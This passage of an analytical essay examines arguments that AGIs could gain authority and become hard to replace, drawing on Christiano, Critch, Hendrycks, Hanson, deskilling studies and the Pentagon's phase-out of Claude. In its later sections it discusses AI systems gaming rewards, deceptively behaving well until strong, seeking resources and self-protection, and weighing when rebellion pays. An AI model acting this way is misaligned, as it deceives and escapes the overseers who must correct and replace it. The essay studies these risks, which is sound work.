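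Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum gives the most extreme version of the argument from speed. He thought the world economy's doubling time might fall to between a week and a month. If the economy doubled every month, a committee that met every three months would find it eight times as large at each meeting as at the last. Organisations in such a world would have good reason to put fast machine minds in positions of authority rather than wait for the committee. However, no economy has ever grown at anything like that rate, and at ordinary rates of growth most boards can wait a few days for a decision.

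Sotala and Yampolskiy report an objection by the AI ethicist Blay Whitby, who observes that the most intelligent people have not consistently acquired the most authority. This is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically leads to power. But clever people usually have to win authority from rivals who want it too, whereas a busy manager who is glad to be rid of the work could simply give it to an AGI.

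### Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could lose control even while AI systems do what they are asked. In his account, the problem starts because machine learning improves by trial and error, so it is best at pursuing goals that people can measure easily and soon. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true.

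Christiano expects the difference to grow as AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals. In his scenario, police forces reduce complaints partly by hiding their failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People notice some of these problems and choose better measures, until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. By then, human intentions have less effect on the future than the measures do.

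Schools that teach to the test already have this problem on a small scale. But people can often tell when a measure has stopped working, as when parents notice that a child with good marks can't write a letter. Christiano's forecast depends on AI obscuring such failures faster than it helps people notice them. He argues that trial and error can't teach a system to improve someone's understanding unless someone can measure understanding. This is plausible, but people could also use AI systems to check one another's claims, and he doesn't show that this would fail.

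The second half of Christiano's account concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training because good performance brings more influence, and at first they would be useful and look harmless. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce them. If they spread widely, society might become unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Military leaders might then give an order and find that nothing happened. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagines people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. Together these would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

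In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine causes it. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that would have much the same result whoever took part. In the "production web" story, companies automate their management and find that they can do business fastest with other automated companies. Those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing eventually supply one another with everything they need. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

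Christiano objected that a company run by an AI that truly served its shareholders would not behave like this. Such an AI would explain the danger to the board and put as much effort into securing food and oxygen as into building factories. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to stop asking. Regular board meetings make a company slower than its rivals, so the board gives them up. Every board would prefer that all of them kept meeting, but they stop because the companies cannot reach an agreement with one another.

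Critch's reply is convincing about supervision. Boards might well give it up even if they would prefer to keep it, and step 3 needs no more than that. The reply is much less convincing about extinction, which would also require boards to keep failing to agree when their own lives were in danger. Companies already operate under common rules, such as limits on pollution, that prevent the careful ones from losing out.

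Hendrycks adds that competition would shape AI systems as well as companies. Natural selection needs variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in success. AI systems could meet all three, because firms would give them different goals and limits, copy the most successful and abandon the rest. A system told not to get *caught* breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour "selfish" systems, which spread with little regard for people.

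Hanson also expected strong selection among machine minds, but thought it might favour docile ones. If docile minds were the most productive, investors would make trillions of copies of them. He and Hendrycks can both be right, depending on which traits buyers can see. Dog breeders have produced gentle dogs because they can soon tell which dogs are aggressive. A firm can see at once that a system is profitable, but it may not discover for years that the profits came from fraud. Inspections and legal liability would make it more costly to choose a dishonest system, so the outcome depends a good deal on human institutions. Docile systems could also hold great influence, because an obedient agent given a vague instruction still has to decide how to carry it out.

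### Institutions that serve people because they need them

These accounts all concern what machines decide, while *Gradual Disempowerment* focuses more on the leverage that people lose. It argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought. If they came to need people less, both sources of influence would weaken. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems in one would also spread to the others, as when a rich industry buys influence over the law. Eventually people might be unable to affect what happens, or even to keep themselves alive.

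The most original of these claims is that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. The paper illustrates this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mostly for their own benefit, and the customer can pay because she does useful work too. None of them has to care about her. If machines did all the work and the income went elsewhere, the market might work as efficiently as before but stop producing what she wanted. People have never lived in an economy that didn't need them, so they may not realise how much of their influence comes from being needed.

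The paper applies similar reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it has usually disappeared along with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed its human followers.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. Most do little paid work, but they keep influence because they have savings, pensions and votes. Shops compete for their custom, and governments are careful not to offend them. However, they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and working people still run the shops and the government. Savings and votes might not be enough if nobody's work were needed, especially in a state that could also do without human soldiers and taxpayers.

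*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of loss. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, which resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs. The six claims don't imply that the first will inevitably lead to the second. A small share of a vast economy could support everyone comfortably if people could defend that share.

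People could also lose leverage without AGIs gaining any influence of their own. If one family owned all the machines and the machines obeyed it perfectly, everyone else would be as powerless as if the machines were in charge. The paper's argument is therefore broader than step 3, and evidence that workers have lost bargaining power would not show that AGIs have gained it.

### What people already delegate

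*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how ordinary users hand decisions to AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on three risks: distorting the user's view of reality, replacing the user's moral judgement, and taking over decisions and actions that depended on the user's values. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does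 afterwards. In a test against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the person's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

Severe cases of each of the three types were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The most common type, distortion of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health or society, but less than 1 per cent of those about software, the subject of roughly 40 per cent of all conversations.

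Users who handed over decisions typically asked what to say to a partner or a relative and then appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. About one in 5,600 conversations (0.018 per cent) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. Some users came back to say they regretted the message and that it hadn't sounded like them. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the study uses for illustration, there would be about 18,000 of these cases daily. The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't tell the chatbot.

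The researchers also looked at conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, though perhaps only because different kinds of people were giving feedback. The most important result for step 3 is that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The mechanisms in the furniture firm and the freight business depend on saving time and money, but many people seem to hand over personal decisions because they like doing so.

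The study provides much less evidence about influence in the economy, because it covers private conversations and its scale counts help with technical or low-stakes tasks as no disempowerment. To connect their findings to the economy, Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the human members of successful teams mostly pass on what the AI suggests, important work may come to reflect human values less while people still officially do it. The study doesn't test whether this is happening.

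AIs can take over work faster than they gain influence. In OpenAI's research department, agents already do most of the work, but people still make most of the choices about what to research.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes that researchers track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Both measures would be useful, but official records could badly understate them. When the furniture maker's manager still signed every contract, the records would have shown her making every decision and the system spending nothing without supervision. Counting how often she rejected the system's first choice, or looked at an offer it had left out, would reveal more.

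## Why would AGIs become harder to replace?

A hospital that is unhappy with the AI system reading its scans could buy a rival system, give the scans back to doctors, or keep the system and have its developer correct it. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that AGIs would become ever more difficult to replace, but do not distinguish between these options, which get harder for different reasons. Switching requires a rival that is good enough, and going back to people requires people who can still do the work. Correction requires somebody who can recognise the fault and a system that accepts the change.

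These options also protect against different dangers. If one developer's AGIs stopped obeying, customers could switch to another's. But if similar training had produced the same fault in every developer's AGIs, switching wouldn't help. Going back to people is the only option that would work if nobody could trust any AGI, so step 4 depends mostly on how hard going back would become.

### Switching and correcting

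Replacing one AI model with another has been routine so far. Developers release new models every few months, and customers can often switch by changing a single setting. A model is harder to remove once an organisation has built it into its most sensitive work. The best test of how much harder has come from the US military.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Some civilian agencies acted at once. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff only in December, immediately told them it was disabling the system. The military had more trouble, because Claude was the only AI model on its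 classified systems. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that defence officials expected the switch to be complex, and that xAI's Grok, one possible substitute, might not be equivalent.

A Pentagon memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. It allowed exemptions only for critical work "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military was using Claude in the war on Iran at the time. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ran out on 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by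 October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department expected to finish moving its classified work the following month.

The military thus needed about seven months to remove the only model on its classified systems, even though several rivals wanted the work and Anthropic had promised to help with the transition. Political support for the move also wavered. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in September a Pentagon official insisted Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, after the commerce secretary had suggested that the company and the president were "in tune". Seven months is slow for an emergency, but it shows that the military's dependence on Claude was far from permanent. However, the Pentagon sought other AI models to replace Claude, so the case shows little about how hard it would be to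 return the work to people.

Removing a model could take longer once thousands of companies use it. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, release models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Nobody can switch off the downloaded copies centrally, and a company that has customised its copy would have to repeat that work on the replacement.

Users sometimes oppose a model's replacement too. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model many people liked for its warmth. Some users said they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Companies can spend more than users to defend a model, and Anthropic brought two lawsuits over the Pentagon's decision. An AGI would therefore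 not have to resist replacement itself if enough people did so for it, and one that ran hospitals and pension funds would have far more defenders than GPT-4o had.

AI may also make software easier to replace, because AI agents can rewrite a program in another programming language. For example, an agent might take two weeks to rewrite a 500,000-line program that would take a team of programmers a year.

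Organisations often keep bad systems because nobody dares to touch the old code, so cheap rewrites would weaken what step 4 says about switching. But they might make it harder to go back to people. If the new version was as long as the old one, a programmer who could carefully read 400 lines an hour would need about seven months of 40-hour weeks to read it all. Automatic tests can show that the program works, but maintainers who have never read it may need AI to change it.

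Correcting a model can be quicker than replacing it. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering, days after releasing it. Users could easily see the fault, and OpenAI still had the earlier version. A hiring system whose judgement had slowly worsened over several years would be much harder to correct, because people might not notice the decline or know which earlier version to restore.

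### What going back to people would cost

A simple model shows what would make it expensive to return the work to people:

*C* = *s* × (*k* + *g* × *T*)

*C* is the cost in years of the whole economy's output, and *s* is the share of all work that AGIs do. Retraining people to do that work costs *k* years of that work's output. During the *T* years they spend relearning it, they produce a fraction *g* less than they will once they are competent. The values in the table are invented.

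| | *s* | *k* | *g* | *T* | Cost in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIs do little, people keep their skills | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| AGIs do most work, people keep their skills | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| AGIs do little, people lose their skills | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.45 |
| AGIs do most work, people lose their skills | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 3.6 |

The output lost by going back to human workers rises from about 11 days' worth in the top row to more than three and a half years' worth in the bottom row. The larger share of work done by AGIs makes the loss 8 times as large, and the decline in people's skills multiplies that by 15. A society could therefore let AGIs do four-fifths of its work and still go back with a loss of about three months' output, provided that people kept their skills.

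A high cost of replacing AGIs would also make people tolerate more from them. If AGIs began to waste a tenth of the economy's output every year, replacing them at a cost of 0.03 years of output would pay for itself within four months. At a cost of 3.6 years of output, it would take 36 years, and many governments would put up with the waste.

The model probably underestimates how hard it would be to go back to human workers. In the bottom row, the economy loses 56 per cent of its output in each of the five years and has to pay for retraining out of what is left. People might accept losing mostly entertainment, but not food and electricity. The formula also ignores the possibility that AGIs do the work better than people ever could. If fully retrained people produced only half as much as the AGIs had, output in the bottom row would stay 40 per cent lower permanently.

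### How quickly do people lose a skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors there still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

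The study can't establish that the tool caused the drop of about a fifth, though such a quick decline would be alarming if it had. The patients before and after differed, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. But more of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. However, the doctors found advanced adenomas just as often as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season may have affected the result, and it found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skills.

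Norwegian doctors showed no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar tool. The experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, which was not a significant change after adjustment for differences between patients. Since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients and the Norwegians had stopped, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But the less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss.

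Training with AI may even help doctors. In a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had learned with computer-aided detection later performed better than those who had trained without it (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

For this skill, then, *T* may be only months. But all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, and the tool helped with only one part of the job. If an AGI did the whole examination, they would get no practice, and we can't tell from these studies how much they would remember after ten years.

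Experiments on learning find more consistent losses, at least when people let AI do the thinking. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people a chatbot for 11 fraction problems, then took it away for three more. This group solved 71 per cent of the last three, against 77 per cent for people who never had it. Within the chatbot group, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but it may have excluded more of the weaker participants from the group without AI. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to add fractions, so the participants had probably lost practice or patience more than skill. They were also paid the same whether or not their answers were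 right, so they had little reason to try hard.

In another experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. They found that AI help left the programmers with a weaker understanding and didn't save them a significant amount of time. According to Anthropic, those with AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, and the gap was widest on debugging, which means working out why code fails. Weaker skills make it harder to go back to human workers. They also make it harder to correct AI systems, because programmers who can't find the faults in a machine's work can't tell its developer what to fix.

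*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles were also slower once they had to work alone, solving 3.42 items a minute compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But each person chose whether to ask, so the difference may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a wider range of trials. In one, with about a thousand school pupils, a chatbot that gave answers lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent, but a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. In another, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. But in a third trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain was still there a week later.

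Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across populations, because the trials are small and the large datasets of AI use don't measure what people can do without it. The results seem to depend on how much thinking people still do themselves. Schools have more reason to care about that than employers, who mostly pay for finished work.

### Skills that nobody learns

The risk that young people might stop learning the work is more serious than the risk that experienced workers get out of practice, because someone who has mastered a skill may regain it in months, while a beginner needs years. One reason young people might stop is what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls "anticipatory disinvestment". People have less reason to learn a job they expect machines to take over, even if the machines can't do it yet.

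Suppose training as a radiologist costs $300,000 in fees and lost earnings, and adds $500,000 to lifetime earnings. A student who thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will take the job before she benefits expects to gain only $250,000, which is less than the training costs, so she chooses another career. If many students do the same, hospitals run short of radiologists and buy machines to fill the gap, so the forecast can come true even if it was wrong at first.

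However, shortages also raise pay, which attracts students back. Institutions can also ignore a bad forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals kept training them, and radiologists remained in demand for years.

Employment data suggest that fewer young people are learning to program on the job. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll records up to 2025, which show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12 per cent. AI may not have caused all of this, but the effect on training is the same regardless.

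Societies have made up for such losses before, mainly by teaching harder mental work in schools as machines took over the simpler work. Fan doubts that this will happen automatically again, because students now hand over the harder work as well. In 574,740 student conversations with Claude, students most often asked it to create something (about 40 per cent) or analyse something (30 per cent). These figures don't measure whether students learn less as a result.

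If everyone with a skill had retired, *T* would be the time needed to train beginners, which is more than a decade for a surgeon. Few people would be left to teach them, and AGIs could do the teaching only while they still cooperated. Human skills would therefore be much easier to rebuild before anyone urgently needed them.

### Why it is hard to go back alone

Skilled people might still be unable to take work back if everything around them had changed to suit machines. In some warehouses, software already assigns each item to wherever there is room. The workers can still carry boxes, but they couldn't find anything without the software. The furniture maker whose AI system took over purchasing might have a similar problem. It could hire a human buyer, but the buyer would have nobody to call if its suppliers had replaced their sales staff with software. The suppliers would have to go back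 to people as well, and so would the companies that supply them.

AGIs would be even harder to replace if many organisations relied on the same models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that essential institutions that depend on the same models may all fail together. Hospitals, banks and power companies would then have to go back to human workers at the same time, and would compete for the few people who remembered how to do the work. The cost model treats *T* as fixed, but it would rise as more organisations made this change at once.

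A firm that went back to human workers by itself would also bear a cost that its competitors avoided. Suppose that AGIs do half of its work, that *k* and *g* are both 0.3, and that people need a year to relearn. Going back would cost the firm 0.3 years of output, or three years' profit if its profit were 10 per cent of output, and its running costs might then stay higher than its competitors'. The firm would have been better off never handing the work over, because it would have had no retraining to pay for. Competition that only encourages firms to adopt AGIs could therefore make giving them up ruinous.

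A rule that applied to every firm would remove this disadvantage, although each would still have to pay for retraining. The Pentagon did something similar on a small scale when it gave every military contractor the same 180 days to stop using Claude on military work.

### When would the loss be permanent?

A change can be hard to undo without being permanent. A country that built its railways to an awkward gauge, for example, can still rebuild them if it is willing to pay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore proposes a demanding test, in which people have permanently lost their influence only if they have no realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this test as long as people can still overrule the systems, replace them, or change the institutions that use them.

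By this standard, even the society in the bottom row of the table hasn't permanently lost control, because it could go back if its people were willing to be much poorer for several years. The loss would be permanent if they couldn't survive those years because food or electricity ran out before enough of them had relearned how to supply it.

A society would be much more likely to survive if it took work back from the AGIs gradually. It could start with farming and power stations, and the people who relearned that work could support and teach the others. But the AGIs would have to keep doing everything else in the meantime. If they had stopped obeying, people might have to take back all the work at once. So people's chance of recovering may depend on starting while the AGIs still cooperate.

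In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that it could become unrealistic, for economic reasons alone, for humans to recover their ability to govern. In Sahoo's model, governments keep moving experts and money from long-term planning to whatever crisis is most visible. Once human ability to govern falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution is willing to spend. In the simulations, this happens after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions.

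Those dates follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real governments. The threshold also depends on what people choose to pay for. Countries spend a great deal on armies they hope never to use, and they could also pay to maintain human expertise as a backup.

People may not want to replace AGIs. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AGIs that faithfully serve people's interests and make better decisions than people do. People who made their own choices would get worse results, so most would stop and gradually lose the ability to choose well. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage their own affairs. A judge can end a conservatorship, but if all of humanity were in one, there would be no independent judge to decide that people were ready to take charge again. This argument is speculative, and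 it requires people to give up their own judgement in nearly every part of life, which goes far beyond anything in the studies of doctors and students.

Organisations could find out how dependent they are on AI by working without it for a few days each year and recording how much less they produce. They could use the results to calculate *g*, and longer trials would show how quickly people recover. An insurance company that processed only four-fifths of its usual claims would know that going back to working without AI was expensive but possible. A hospital that couldn't run the trial without endangering patients would need to rebuild some of its skills first.

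## Would AGIs stay obedient, and does the argument need them not to?

A hospital that can't work without its AI system has little to fear from it as long as the system keeps doing what the hospital wants. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the possibility of AGIs no longer obeying in a single clause: "even if they no longer remained subservient". An AGI is subservient if it acts as a tool of its owners or users and lets them correct or replace it.

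The wording suggests that AGIs would obey at first and stop later, which could happen in several ways. An AGI might have had other aims all along and behaved well because doing so served them. Retraining or experience on the job might change its aims. Or its aims might stay the same while the world changed, so that pursuing them no longer produced the results its owner wanted.

### Goals that are hard to write down

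People find it very hard to say exactly what they value. According to a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, every moral theory so far would have unwelcome results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, for example, might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply. Getting most values right might not be enough. The survey cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a machine that has every human value except novelty and fills a solar system with minds that repeat one excellent experience forever. Since cultures and generations have always differed in their values, machines might only need to respect a small core of values, but it is unclear what belongs in that core.

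These examples are older than today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Such a model can usually tell that someone who asks to be happier doesn't want brain surgery. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. As Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Artificial Intelligence*, developers may reward the wrong behaviour by accident. One system that was rewarded for earning points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. A system may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Shah and colleagues (2022) trained a system to gather apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so where there were no monsters.

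Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek resources and protect itself. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to rent more computers, and it couldn't prove anything if someone switched it off. They therefore expect that AGIs following standard economic reasoning would tend to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

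How far this is true depends on the AGIs' goals. A system booking a restaurant for tonight gains nothing from money it would need a year to earn. The reasoning applies much better to a system that manages a pension fund for forty years, the kind of job people would hand over in step 3. Bales and colleagues report that the engineer Eric Drexler thinks developers could build advanced AI without goals in this sense. They also report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reply that systems with goals are better at complicated work, so customers may well prefer them.

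Some authors in the survey see little danger. Whitby argues that AGIs will have no particular motive to act against people, and Jenkins argues that a machine will do so only if someone programs it to value itself above them. However, the boat-racing system ignored the race even though nobody programmed it to and it had no motive to act against its developers.

### What a good record proves

Most people will judge AGIs by their past behaviour. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this could mislead them. He imagines AI systems causing fewer accidents as they become smarter, so that people reasonably conclude that smarter machines are safer. That conclusion would fail for a system clever enough to realise that people give more freedom to machines that behave well. Whatever its aims, it would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so people could learn little from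 its record about what it would do once it was strong.

Suppose a firm tries out a new purchasing system. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is sound, a 10 per cent chance that it is careless and gets one order in 100 badly wrong, and a 10 per cent chance that it is opportunistic and will behave perfectly until it can do something serious. After 500 orders without a mistake, the chance that the system is careless falls below 0.1 per cent. But the chance that it is opportunistic rises slightly, to 11 per cent, because an opportunistic system would have produced the same perfect record as a sound one. Another 5,000 good orders would hardly change that figure.

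These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the initial 10 per cent. If developers had good reason to think that training almost never produced opportunistic systems, the firm could relax. But that reason would have to come from something other than the record.

Banks have a similar problem with their employees, since an embezzler may have an excellent record for twenty years. Many banks make staff in sensitive posts take two weeks' holiday in a row, so that somebody else does their work and might notice a fraud. A firm could do the same with an AGI if it still had somebody else who could do the work. This check becomes harder as the firm relies more on the AGI, and firms tend to rely more on an AGI with a long good record.

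### Hanson's docile machines

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that machine minds could be selfish or even malevolent, but he expected investors to copy mainly minds with a record of cooperative work.

This kind of selection should be good at removing machines that are openly lazy or quarrelsome. It helps less against the danger Bostrom describes, because buyers who judge by past performance will choose opportunistic minds as readily as docile ones. Hanson's buyers would at least know something about the person whose brain they were copying, but buyers of today's models lack that information because the models aren't copies of a particular person.

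His other argument, that machines which trade with people have little reason to fight them, doesn't require the machines to be docile. Even a selfish AGI could lose a great deal by rebelling. Let *C* be what the AGI gets if it continues to cooperate, *S* what it gets if a rebellion succeeds, and *F* what it gets if a rebellion fails. Rebellion pays on average only if the chance of success is greater than

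(*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If *C* is 60, *S* is 100, and *F* is 0 because people would switch off an AGI that rebelled and failed, the AGI needs a chance of success above 60 per cent to gain by rebelling. But if people couldn't manage without the AGI, they might have to keep it running even after a failed rebellion. If that raised *F* to 40, the AGI would need a chance of only about 33 per cent. If people also had less to offer in trade, so that *C* fell to 45, it would need only about 8 per cent. Trade therefore protects people best while they can still replace AGIs and still have something that AGIs want.

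Hanson compared humans and robots to short and tall people, who live and trade together without planning to murder one another. The comparison ignores differences in rank. In his scenario, huge numbers of machines earn barely enough to pay for their energy and space, and some may be legal slaves, while human property owners grow rich. Tall people as a group have never been in the machines' position. However, present AI systems may have no grievances at all, in which case neither the comparison nor this objection applies to them.

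### Clever agents and their employers

Economists have long studied a similar problem among people, called the principal-agent problem. When a landowner (the "principal") hires a steward (the "agent") who knows more about the estate and may want different things, it is difficult to get the steward to serve the landowner's interests. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory, along with the law on people who act for others, to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined much of what AI researchers now call "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

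*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares giving goals to an AI system with writing a contract. A contract to supply peas might not mention what happens if the peas are rotten, and perhaps no contract can cover every possibility. Courts and custom fill many of these gaps in contracts between people. The survey quotes a similar observation by the economist James Miller that judges need a lot of common sense to apply a law because lawmakers couldn't foresee every case.

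Christiano forecasts that AI systems will pursue measurable substitutes for what people want until people lose control. This looks like a principal-agent problem on a huge scale. In a 2019 blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that nothing in the economics of agency supports the forecast of such a disaster.

Hanson's reply relies on the ideas of agency rent and agency failure. An agency rent is the extra income that agents earn because nobody can see everything they know and do. Agency failure is what the principal, the person they work for, loses because the agent doesn't do quite what the principal wants. Hanson thinks it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If a steward earns £1 million a year for an estate and skims off 5 per cent, the owner keeps £950,000. A cleverer steward who earns £10 million and skims off the same share takes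 ten times as much, but the owner keeps £9.5 million.

Economists have found many conditions that tend to make agents harder to manage, including when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are a poor guide to effort, when few others could do the work, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another. Hanson points out that greater intelligence is not one of these conditions. The standard models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses are usually modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

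Hanson is right that a more intelligent agent isn't automatically a worse one. People hire surgeons and lawyers who know far more than they do, and usually benefit. But the models he relies on usually assume that the principal is perfectly rational too. They also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, even if not what the agent actually does. An agent in such a model may shirk, but can't do harm in a way the principal never imagined, so the models can't be used to estimate how much people might lose to actions they didn't foresee. Most also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Economists have written very few models in which the agent is more rational than the principal, and small changes in the assumptions can change the results a great deal.

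Hanson answers that critics can say this about any theory, since all theories make assumptions. If unforeseen actions caused many of the losses in ordinary life, economists would have had good reason to study them, so anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why. The demand is reasonable, and his own list partly meets it. AGIs that worked too fast for people to follow could hide more, and thousands of copies of one model might coordinate more easily than thousands of human employees do. But copying would also help owners, who could easily replace any one copy, and competition between different developers' models would keep rents down.

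The example doesn't mention that the young monarch is protected by relatives, rival ministers and judges, who are as clever as the chief minister and can see what he is doing. People less capable than their AGIs would need other AGIs to protect them in this way, and those AGIs would be useful only if they didn't share the same faults.

People could lose influence even without paying large rents. Suppose people start out owning all wealth, which earns 10 per cent a year, and AIs keep 5 per cent of what people's wealth earns. People spend most of the rest, so their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, while the AIs reinvest everything they earn. After about 41 years the AIs own half of all wealth, although people are more than three times as rich as when they started. This could happen only if AIs could keep what they earned. Hanson grants that under some property rules AIs could save and eventually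 control most capital, but he treats this as a well-known concern separate from Christiano's.

Rents also measure only what the principal loses on the job itself. In AD 41 officers of the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Caligula, whom it was their job to protect. The amount he had overpaid them, if any, would not measure that loss.

### How models behaved in 2026

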